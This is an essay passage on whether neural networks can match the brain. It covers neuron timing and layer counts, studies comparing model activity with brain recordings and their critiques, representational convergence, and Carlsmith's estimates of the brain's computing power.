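The 10 milliseconds should measure how long a neuron takes to pass on a signal, not how often it fires. Thorpe and Michel Imbert estimated this delay in 1989 from recordings in monkeys. Some neurons deep in a monkey's visual system respond to a face about 100 milliseconds after it appears, and a signal from the eye crosses about ten synapses to reach them. That leaves about 10 milliseconds for each stage.

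Even a neuron that fires 100 times a second produces only one spike in 10 milliseconds, and a single spike cannot convey a rate. This is a problem for the usual comparison between a unit's output and a neuron's firing rate. A group of neurons can convey a rate in that time if more of them fire when the signal is stronger. Groups also react faster than the argument assumes. *Cortical Specializations Underlying Fast Computations* (Volgushev, 2016) reviews evidence that groups of cortical neurons can respond to a change in their input within 1 to 3 milliseconds. If we ignore the time signals take to travel along axons, 33 to 100 steps then fit in a tenth of a second.

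The steps may not be as separate as the layers of a network, either. *The time course of visual processing* describes an experiment in which each photograph was followed by a second image, or mask, to interrupt its processing. People's accuracy at spotting animals rose quickly as the delay before the mask grew, and levelled off at about 40 to 60 milliseconds. The paper concludes that information builds up almost continuously at each stage, which suggests that later stages start work before earlier ones have finished.

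These corrections change the number of layers more than they weaken the argument. AlexNet had eight layers with adjustable weights in 2012, and by the end of 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft had trained an image-recognition network with 152. A network with one layer for each of 100 steps can therefore be built.

### How many layers make a neuron

The premise that a unit can do what a neuron does is harder to defend. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London tested it by training artificial networks to imitate one neuron. Nobody can record all the inputs and outputs of a living neuron, so they used a detailed simulation of a rat pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron. They sent random patterns of spikes to the simulated cell's synapses and trained a network to predict, for every millisecond, whether the cell would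 fire.

The researchers first tested a much simpler model of a neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually forgets them and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit between input and output imitated this model almost perfectly. Imitating the realistic cell took seven layers of 128 units, or 896 units in all. This larger network scored 0.991 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. This means that if we pick a random moment when the cell fired and a random moment when it did not, the network rates a spike as more likely at the first moment 99.1% of the time. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here because a cell that fires once a second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a network that always predicted silence would be right 99.9% of the time.

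In the journal version of the study (2021), the researchers put the requirement at five to eight layers. Most of this depth comes from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapses that let in more current when the nearby membrane is already excited. The combined effect of neighbouring synapses active together can therefore exceed the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough.

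If each of the ten steps needs five to eight layers, a tenth of a second corresponds to 50 to 80 layers, and a ten-layer network covers only one or two neurons in a row. In Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021), Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind suggested that an image network with 50 layers might be equivalent to ten real neurons. Michael London, who co-wrote the study, warned against reading too much into such figures, because the relation between a network's layers and its complexity is not obvious. A network with fewer but much wider layers might also work.

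The count also depends on the kind of network used to imitate the cell. The networks in the original study have no memory, so they have to work out the cell's state afresh from its recent inputs. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with about 20 internal quantities that fade over time, as the voltage in a neuron does, and are updated by a small network with one hidden layer. One version matched the same simulated cell with about 8,000 parameters, while the memoryless network needed around 10 million. But the hidden layer was still necessary, so a plain weighted sum is a poor imitation of this cell even with memory.

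The number of layers is different for other cells and other standards of accuracy. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* reports that Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel found in 2003 that two layers could predict a pyramidal neuron's output, but that work of that period aimed to reproduce average firing rates, not individual spikes. At two layers per neuron, ten steps would be equivalent to 20 layers. In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, a single layer reached 95% accuracy for a cerebellar granule cell, the most numerous kind of neuron in the human brain. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* suggests that human pyramidal neurons are harder to imitate than those of rats.

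So one unit cannot replace one neuron in general, and the ten-layer version of the argument fails. A weaker version still holds, because a small network of ordinary units can replace at least a simulated neuron. Real neurons may do things that the simulation leaves out, in which case a replacement would need more layers or units. This version would fail only if no network of a practical size were enough.

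### Loops and width

In the simplest artificial networks, signals travel in one direction, while the brain is full of loops. Feldman and colleagues used loops in their own models, including one with 26 units that interprets a line drawing of a cube that people can see in two ways. Units that fit the same interpretation excite each other, and units that fit different interpretations inhibit each other, until one interpretation wins.

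Loops between neurons don't increase the number of steps the brain can take in a given time. Suppose neurons A and B excite each other. A's activity at step three depends on B's at step two, which depends on A's at step one. We can reproduce this without a loop by building three layers that each contain a copy of A and B. Engineers call this unrolling, and it turns any network that runs for ten steps into a ten-layer network without loops. The brain also starts each tenth of a second with leftover activity, such as an expectation of what it is about to see. The unrolled network would need this activity as an extra input.

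Experiments suggest that depth can replace loops. In 2019 Kohitij Kar and colleagues studied photographs that monkeys recognise easily but one-way networks often get wrong. The monkeys' brains took about 30 milliseconds longer to identify the objects in these photographs than in others, long enough for signals to go round a loop. Very deep networks and shallow networks with loops both predicted this late brain activity better than shallower one-way networks did.

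Unrolling the whole brain would give each layer a copy of every neuron, with 100 trillion connections between one layer and the next. AlexNet had about 650,000 units and 60 million weights, so the unrolled brain would have over a million times as many weights even if every layer shared the same ones. AlexNet could still sort photographs into a thousand categories, which shows that some quick tasks need only a network far smaller than the brain. But Sutskever's claim about ten-layer networks depends heavily on the word "large", because the argument guarantees success only for a network as wide as the brain and does not show that any smaller amount of computing is enough.

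Even this generous limit is useful, because the universal approximation theorem sets none. The brain cannot be using a method that needs more neurons than it has. For example, Feldman notes that each eye sends about a million fibres to the brain, so giving every pair of points in one eye's view its own neuron would take 10¹² neurons, more than ten times as many as the brain has. If a reasonable number of artificial units can replace each neuron, then a network of roughly known size can do what people do at a glance.

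### Whether training finds the weights

Copying a person's connections into a network would settle the matter, but nobody can yet do this reliably even for a worm, so developers have to find the weights by training. The speed of neurons has no bearing on whether that will succeed.

Kaiming He and colleagues found a clear case of this gap in 2015. They trained two image networks of the same plain design, one with 20 layers and one with 56. The deeper network could in principle do at least as well, since its first 20 layers could use the shallower network's weights and the other 36 could pass the result on unchanged. Yet it made more errors, even on the examples it had trained on, so training had missed weights that would have done better. The researchers then added connections that add each layer's input to its output, so that a layer has to learn only what to change. With this design, deeper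 networks did better than shallower ones.

Sutskever gave a separate argument about training in the 2020 interview. He thought a big network with plenty of labelled examples "must succeed" because backpropagation would find good weights, and his main doubt was whether there would be enough computing power. Experiments such as Martens's supported this view, and AlexNet soon added more evidence. Sutskever also said in the interview that it is not self-evident why a learning rule for a giant network should work at all.

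### Tasks that take minutes or days

The number of steps grows in proportion to the time a task takes. The table below assumes 10 milliseconds per step and the five to eight layers per neuron from the rat study.

| Activity | Time | Steps | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object, in Sutskever's argument | 0.1 seconds | 10 | 50–80 |
| The first sign of recognition in Thorpe's experiment | 0.15 seconds | 15 | 75–120 |
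| The longest task under Ng's rule | 1 second | 100 | 500–800 |
| A minute's thought | 60 seconds | 6,000 | 30,000–48,000 |
| A working day | 8 hours | 2.9 million | 14–23 million |

A claim about ten layers, or even 80, therefore doesn't extend to proving a theorem or running a company. Long tasks also differ in kind from short ones. Someone who works on a problem for a week makes notes, runs tests and talks to colleagues. They also learn, which changes their synapses, so a copy of their connections made on Monday would be out of date by Friday.

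Networks can take more steps if they run repeatedly. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token requires a pass through all the layers, and the model then adds it to the text that it reads on the next pass. Reasoning models use this process to write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out a chain of up to a million layer-steps. At five to eight layers per neuron and 10 milliseconds per neuron step, a brain would take 21 to 33 minutes to carry out a chain that long.

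A mathematical result, again about which weights exist, supports the value of chaining. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied idealised transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If a standard conjecture holds, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that must answer at once cannot solve certain problems that require many sequential steps. If it can write intermediate tokens first, it can solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the problem's length.

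A network that can handle each tenth of a second of human thought may still be unable to handle a minute, which is 600 of them in a row. The brain passes the activity of billions of neurons from each tenth of a second to the next, while a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries only about 17 bits. The model can also look up stored results from earlier passes, but the output of its last layers reaches its first layers only through the tokens. Chaining works well when a person could also have written down the intermediate results, as in algebra. The argument gives less reason to expect chaining to work when a person could not have done so.

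Errors also accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. A system that works for hours has to detect its mistakes and choose what to do next, and speed does not guarantee that it can do either.

Sutskever made a similar distinction in a passage of his 2024 talk, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*. He linked the tenth of a second to intuition, which he said deep learning had essentially been replicating, and described reasoning as less predictable. The research organisation METR reports that AI systems now complete some software tasks that take skilled people many hours, but the evidence for this comes from testing the systems themselves.

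## Whether artificial networks work like brains inside

The argument from speed counts the steps that brains and networks take. Neuroscientists also compare what happens during those steps, by giving brains and networks the same pictures or sentences and recording the activity of both. Since 2014 they have often found that a network's activity predicts a brain's. Two systems that represent the world alike might also be able to do the same things, so this looks like good evidence that networks of today's kind could match a brain, unless the similarity comes from how researchers measure it or has little to do with ability.

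### Predicting a brain from a network

Researchers predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of many network units' activities, because individual units do not correspond to particular neurons. Suppose two units have activities of 1 and 0 for one photograph and 0 and 1 for another, and a neuron responds with 3 spikes to the first photograph and 5 to the second. Weights of 3 and 5 fit both responses. If the units have activities of 2 and 1 for a new photograph, the prediction is 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11 spikes, which the researchers compare with the neuron's real response. They must test on items that were not used to set the weights, because a weighted sum of enough units can fit any set of recordings, even pure noise.

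Researchers often express the predictions' accuracy as a correlation, which is 1 if predictions and recordings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Even a perfect model would fall short of 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same input. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach, based on how consistent the recordings are. The brain score is the correlation divided by this ceiling.

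In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues used three sets of recordings with ceilings of 0.32, 0.20 and 0.17. Because a brain score is the correlation divided by the ceiling, a correlation of 0.16 would give a score of 50% on the most reliable set and 94% on the least reliable.

A brain score of 100% can still leave most of the recorded activity unexplained. The share of variation that a prediction captures is roughly the square of its correlation, so with a ceiling of 0.32, a perfect score captures about 10% of it. Recordings from a monkey's visual cortex are much more consistent, with a ceiling of 0.82 cited by Schrimpf and colleagues, so the results on vision are based on better data than those on language.

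### The main results

For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues showed two macaques 5,760 images of objects such as boats, faces and chairs, in varied positions against unrelated backgrounds. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the pathway that recognises objects. They also ran almost 6,000 small convolutional networks on the same images. Networks that sorted the objects better tended to predict the neurons' responses better, with a correlation of 0.78 among the networks the researchers had tuned for sorting.

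The team then built a larger network and tuned it on pictures of different objects. It recognised the test objects as well as a simple classifier using recordings from the monkeys' neurons, and it predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation at a typical site, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. Its top layer matched the inferior temporal cortex, and the layer below matched V4, the area that supplies most of that region's input. The team had not trained the network on brain data. A hypothetical model that knew the category of every object predicted the neurons less well, so the network's match to the brain went beyond giving the same answers.

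Later networks did better still. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports a typical noise-corrected correlation of 0.88 in the same region for one network trained to classify objects, which means the network accounted for about 77% of the explainable variation. Most of this work concerns object recognition. *STSBench* notes that few studies have used natural scenes to test the brain's other main visual pathway, which handles motion.

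Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings of people reading sentences or listening to stories. Two datasets came from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and one from electrodes on the surface of the brain. The best model was GPT2-xl, a version of OpenAI's 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It scored close to 100% on both reading datasets and 32% on the stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the recordings more closely, while performance on other language tasks, such as judging grammar, made no difference. The researchers concluded that the brain's language system is also optimised for prediction.

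Surprisingly, GPT2-xl scored about 51% on average before any training, when its weights were random. The researchers suggested that the network's design was already somewhat brain-like. Random word vectors of the same size scored below 15%, so the number of units alone could not explain the result.

### Simpler explanations of the language scores

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found a more mundane explanation in the same three datasets. Brain activity changes slowly, so scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random between fitting and testing, so neighbouring sentences from one passage often ended up in both sets. To measure the effect, the team built a model that used only information about which scans were close together in the same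 passage, with no information about the language. On the main fMRI dataset it beat GPT2-xl, and it accounted for 82% and 63% of what GPT2-xl explained in the two experiments.

When the team then kept each passage entirely in either the training or the test data, sentence length and position in the passage explained essentially all of the untrained network's score. An untrained GPT2-xl carries this information because its design tags each word with its position, and summing its activity across words gives a larger total for a longer sentence.

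For the trained network, the researchers added static word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. These vectors, together with length and position, accounted for 81% and 90% of what GPT2-xl explained. Features for word senses and sentence structure added less than ten percentage points. On the stories, GPT2-xl did no better than chance.

These controls badly weaken the claim that language models and brains share a way of processing sentences, but they don't show that the two work differently. A brain that understands words should respond to their meanings, and word vectors capture much of that meaning. The larger of the two experiments covered only 384 sentences, and Feghhi and colleagues accept that more data per person might reveal a wider gap between simple features and full models. Richard Antonello and colleagues (2023) used many hours of scans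 per person and found that predictions of brain activity kept improving as language models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters.

Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) gave the best reply. They used GPT2-xl to choose new sentences that should excite or suppress the brain's language regions. The sentences had the predicted effects in people whose scans had not been used to fit the model. Every sentence was six words long and stood alone, so neither length nor position in a passage can explain the result.

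Newer tests support a real but shallow likeness between language models and brains. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that the match between model and brain activity depends on training with human language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But the layers that predicted it best were not the ones expected from measures of word prediction or compressed information. This counts against the theory that brains and models match because both predict the next word. They may match instead because both reflect stable relations between words and meanings.

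*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most negative result. To pass its test, a model had to beat controls such as random features and its own activity shifted in time, reproduce the pattern of similarity between one brain and another, and meet two further conditions. None of 146 comparisons passed. However, the raw predictions were poor to begin with, since only 35 of 414 correlated positively with the recordings. In one of the three main datasets, even another person's brain failed the part of the test that Jia tried on it, so a model's failure on that dataset is weak evidence about the model. Jia does not present the result as a general verdict.

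### Vision, navigation and the choice of design

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a related objection about vision in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). In ordinary photographs, many features occur together. A cat's shape appears along with its fur, so a network that responds to fur can predict the activity of a neuron that responds to shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) separated the two features by giving a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant. People usually saw a cat, while standard networks usually reported an elephant. Bowers and colleagues argued that researchers should rely on experiments like this one, which vary one feature at a time, and that networks do badly on many of them.

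Defenders such as James DiCarlo, who worked on the 2014 study, replied that every model is wrong in some way and that no rival theory offers any prediction of the response to an arbitrary image. They want critics to turn such experiments into standard tests that can be run on any model. Some of the gaps have also narrowed. A 22-billion-parameter vision model that Google described in 2023 classified images by shape rather than texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

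In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design artificial images that would make particular neurons in area V4 of monkeys fire strongly. Many of the neurons fired more strongly at these images than at any of the natural images in the study. This result would be unlikely if the network relied only on coincidences in photographs.

The match between network layers and brain areas is weaker evidence that the two work alike than it first seemed. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on human brain recordings. A network with a separate branch for each of four visual areas accurately predicted activity in those areas without arranging its features in the same order. So a network can fit the recordings without copying the brain's sequence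 of stages, which is often cited as a likeness. Some of that likeness is also there by design, because engineers borrowed part of the sequence from Hubel and Wiesel's account of the visual system.

A study of navigation shows how much such choices can matter. Grid cells are neurons that fire whenever an animal reaches any of a set of places that form a regular triangular pattern across the ground. Several teams had trained networks to track position from speed and direction, and reported that units resembling grid cells appeared on their own. This suggested that evolution and training had both found the natural solution to the task.

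Researchers at MIT then trained more than 11,000 networks on the problem. Very few produced anything like grid cells, and those that did needed specific constraints that brains do not have, Trafton reports in *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain*. Networks that had to report their position as a pair of coordinates did not develop grid cells. Grid cells appeared when the networks had to reproduce the activity of artificial "place cells", each tuned to one location, but only if the researchers gave that tuning a particular shape. Rylan Schaeffer, who worked on the study, said that earlier teams "needed to bake in those results".

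Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had earlier reported grid cells in networks, replied that their theory predicts which settings produce grid cells and that the MIT team had mostly tried other settings. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it implies that learning to navigate is not enough to make a network brain-like. Most of the networks without grid cells still learned to track their position, so networks don't need grid cells to do this.

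### Why representations might converge

Some researchers expect networks to become more like brains as they improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that capable networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design and whether they learn from pictures or text. Fewer ways of representing the world work for a thousand tasks than for one, so networks that learn many tasks should end up alike. Brains also have to do many tasks, so they might arrive at the same model.

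The main measure tests whether two models treat the same items as similar. For each photograph, it takes the ten others that a vision model treats as most similar and the ten captions that a language model treats as most similar to that photograph's caption, then counts how many photographs in the first list have their captions in the second. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with each other. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, even when they had learned only from text. The agreement between vision and language reached just 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two matches in ten. With 1,001 items, unrelated lists would have an expected score of 0.01, so the agreement is above chance but far from complete.

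*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some measures make large networks look more alike than they are. Wider layers produce more agreement by chance when the number of test items is limited. Deeper networks also have more chances of a coincidental match, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

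To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and measured the scores that remained. After the correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of items showed hardly any convergence as networks grew. The models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Brain studies that report only a network's best layer may have the same problem, though Schrimpf and colleagues checked their choice of layer on separate data.

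The agreement that remains may come from shared data. People write the text that language models learn from and take the photographs that vision models learn from. Huh and colleagues give the example of a model that learns only which colour words occur together in text, yet arranges the colours much as human vision does. This shows that a network can learn a lot about how the world looks to people from text alone. Josephine Raugel and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in vision models of one design, where those trained on everyday photographs matched human brains better than those trained on satellite images or pictures of cells.

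If data explain the likeness, it is still useful evidence, because a network and a brain that have found the same regularities can probably both do tasks that depend on them. But in that case we have no reason to expect the likeness to extend to things that people learn but the data leave out. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models cannot converge if they have access to different information, and that a system built for one narrow purpose may not converge at all. They add that researchers often set out to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like models even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

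A study from Ev Fedorenko's group at MIT, described in Quanta Magazine, suggests that networks resemble the brain most where they resemble each other. Language models predicted brain activity better for sentences that different models represented similarly than for sentences they represented differently. This result is consistent with convergence, but shared data would explain it equally well.

### Whether more brain-like networks are more capable

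*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if capable networks and brains converge on the same representations, then bigger, better and longer-trained models should have higher brain scores. Early results agreed with this. But in Yamins and colleagues' study, the networks selected for predicting neurons did not recognise objects as well as those selected for recognising objects, which predicted the neurons equally well. Making a network more brain-like was therefore a poor way to make it more capable in that study.

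Among stronger vision models, the relation between accuracy and similarity to the brain weakens or reverses. Schrimpf and others reported in 2018 that it largely disappeared once networks passed about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Drew Linsley and colleagues (2023) found that the most accurate networks were worse than earlier ones at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex. Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 networks and found that, with more data and parameters, their match to neurons levelled off while their behaviour kept becoming more human-like. However, Raugel and colleagues found that larger models matched human brain scans better, so the result may depend on the recordings and the family of models.

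Language models show a similar pattern. In Schrimpf and colleagues' study, next-word prediction and brain score had a correlation of 0.44, so prediction skill accounted for about a fifth of the differences in brain score between models. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed language models of eight sizes through training. Brain scores rose mainly while the models were learning the rules of language, and were less closely related to world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving for longer. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores weakened once the models surpassed human proficiency in language.

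This makes sense if the scores measure something narrow. The recordings come from regions that process language, and people rely largely on other regions to do arithmetic or plan a project. A model could match the language regions perfectly and still be very bad at both. In 2021, GPT2-xl had nearly perfect scores on two datasets, yet it failed at simple arithmetic and lost track of longer texts. The models that now prove theorems and write software are far more capable, but they could not have scored much higher on those two datasets.

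Nobody outside the companies can run the same test on the strongest closed models, because a brain score requires access to a network's internal activity. We learn far more about what these models can do by giving them tasks than we would from their brain scores. Brain scores would be most useful for predicting abilities that networks do not have yet, but no study has shown that they can predict such abilities.

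### A likeness in the structure of learning

In *The New Associationism* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild compares the general structure of learning in brains and neural networks, setting aside whether brains contain anything like a transformer. Associationism is the old view that people and animals learn by gradually strengthening and weakening associations in response to experience. Critics had long argued that such a simple process could never produce language or reasoning.

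Rothschild argues that most of modern AI relies on one process of this kind, supervised learning, which corrects each output towards a target. The ingenuity is in finding targets. For a language model, the target is a word in the text. For an image generator, it is the random noise that developers added to a picture, and the network learns to identify and remove that noise. A chess program has only a win or a loss at the end of the game, so it learns to predict how promising each position is, using its own later estimates as targets.

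Brains may also construct targets. Some neuroscientists think the brain constantly predicts its next sensations and corrects itself when it is wrong. Dopamine-releasing neurons also seem to signal the difference between expected and actual reward, and the method behind the chess program uses a similar signal. Rothschild's argument does not require brains to adjust their connections by anything like backpropagation.

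This similarity is more likely to matter than a brain score, because learning produces the abilities. But it is very general. Rothschild notes that AI's successes depended on particular architectures as well as on error correction, and that people may be born with biases suited to number, space or other minds. The whole argument depends on whether today's AI is a useful model of human learning. If it is, then human learning is probably associationist at its core.

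The argument also uses the success of AI as evidence about people. On this argument, that success shows that simple error correction can produce sophisticated abilities, which removes an old reason for thinking that networks must fail. Someone who accepts for this reason that people learn as networks do cannot then cite human abilities as new evidence that networks will acquire the ones they still lack.

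## How much computing the brain does

The third conclusion, that a stated amount of computing is enough, requires an estimate of that amount, which similarities between brains and networks do not provide. The most thorough attempt at one is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods for estimating it.

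He asked how many FLOP/s would let a computer perform any mental task that a brain can, without assuming that neurons do arithmetic. He compared this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. An engineer might work out how many bricks would do the work of the steel. That number would be enough, but a better design might need fewer.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's workings in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. A process inside a neuron affects behaviour only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells, so the model can leave out processes that don't. A large part of the estimate is the number of synapses, multiplied by the number of spikes that reach each one per second and by the number of operations needed to model each spike's arrival.

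| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Newer data support the lower estimate of the number of synapses. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of a sample of human cortex of about a cubic millimetre. The sample contained roughly 150 million synapses. The cortex has around 500,000 cubic millimetres of grey matter, so at that density it would have about 7.5 × 10¹³ synapses. Other brain regions add to this total, and one sample may not be typical.

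Older estimates often assumed that neurons fire 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith uses a much lower rate, mainly because the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if cortical neurons averaged just 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

One operation per spike may be enough, because a spike either arrives or does not, and when it arrives the computer only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. The higher figure of 100 allows for complications such as channels at the synapse opening and closing over about 20 milliseconds, for which one engineer budgeted 40 FLOP. Carlsmith guessed that eight-bit numbers would be precise enough. A 2024 study of synapse sizes in the rat hippocampus supports this, finding that each synapse could store between 4.1 and 4.6 bits.

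The model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith estimates that this takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10¹¹ neurons again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The upper figure is about enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that produce a spike, which takes 120 operations per tenth of a millisecond. He estimates a similar range for learning and expects other signals, such as those from non-neuronal cells, to add little. Because these estimates are rough, he keeps 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as the total.

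The total could be too low. If the computer had to update every synapse each millisecond, rather than only when a spike arrived, even one operation per update would come to 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a single neuron uses about 10⁷ FLOP per millisecond, which would come to 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain of such cells.

The evidence for a very high figure has weakened since 2020. Spieler and colleagues' later model of the same cell has about 8,000 parameters. At two FLOP per parameter and 1,000 updates per second, it needs roughly 16 million FLOP/s, or 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small granule cells that are easier to imitate. If only the other 20% need the full model, the total falls to about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, close to the top of Carlsmith's range. Human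 neurons may need more computing than this simulated rat neuron did.

The total could also be much too high, as Carlsmith shows by applying the method to a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Brains may have similar redundancy, since about ten variables can capture much of the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones.

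### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec treated the signal in each of the retina's million output fibres as the detection of an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, a job that took robot vision programs about 100 instructions. He also estimated that the retina processes about ten images per second:

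1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1,000 million instructions per second

Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does the equivalent of 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. An instruction is not exactly a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties in the estimate.

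Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be and signals when an expected flash does not appear. Networks trained to predict the retina's output spikes need far more computing than Moravec estimated. Extrapolating from two of these networks, Carlsmith arrives at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for one retina. But predicting every spike may be harder than extracting the information the brain needs, and nobody has shown that the networks must be so large.

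The multiplier for scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is just as uncertain. The brain has at least 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but up to a million times as many synapses. With that range, Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, and the newer networks give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. The retina also has fewer loops than the cortex and probably changes less with experience, so a cubic millimetre of retina may not do the same amount of computing as a cubic millimetre of cortex.

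Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing from the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures per second. His middle case assumes that human-level classification takes 100 times as much computing and uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity, which gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls these inputs "very made-up". The visual cortex does much more than label pictures, and he compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

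A language model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and writes 50 tokens per second needs 2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. Several openly published models use fewer weights per token and can write working software. So some skilled work needs no more computing than his lowest figure, though other things that brains do might need more.

### Comparing communication

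The amount of information that moves around the brain may indicate how much computing it does, because a processor sits idle if data reach it too slowly, and fast connections are wasted if there are too few processors to use the data. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, describes two estimates of this kind, neither of which he checked in detail.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* measures the brain's communication by counting each spike at a synapse as one step along a connection, which gives 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ steps per second. Eight supercomputers had roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second. If the brain has the same ratio of computing to communication, it does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead compared the brain with a single V100 chip and found that the brain's communication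 was no better than the chip's, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The two estimates are at least 100 times apart because computers differ in their ratio of computing to communication, and nobody knows which of them the brain resembles.

### The limit on energy per operation

Carlsmith's remaining method looks for an upper bound in physics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A bit can be in two states before a computer erases it but only one afterwards. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the total disorder of a system and its surroundings fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered to make up for this. They do so by absorbing heat of at least

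E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

An ordinary operation on two eight-bit numbers leaves one eight-bit result, so it erases at least eight bits. A perfect conventional computer running on the brain's power could do about 10²¹ such operations per second. Today's multiplier designs erase about 512 bits per multiplication, which would lower the maximum to about 10¹⁹.

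The limit applies to erasing information, though, not to computing itself. If a machine adds two numbers and keeps one of them along with the sum, subtraction recovers the other, so the machine has erased nothing. In theory, any computation can be made "reversible" in this way. If the brain worked like this, matching it might take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

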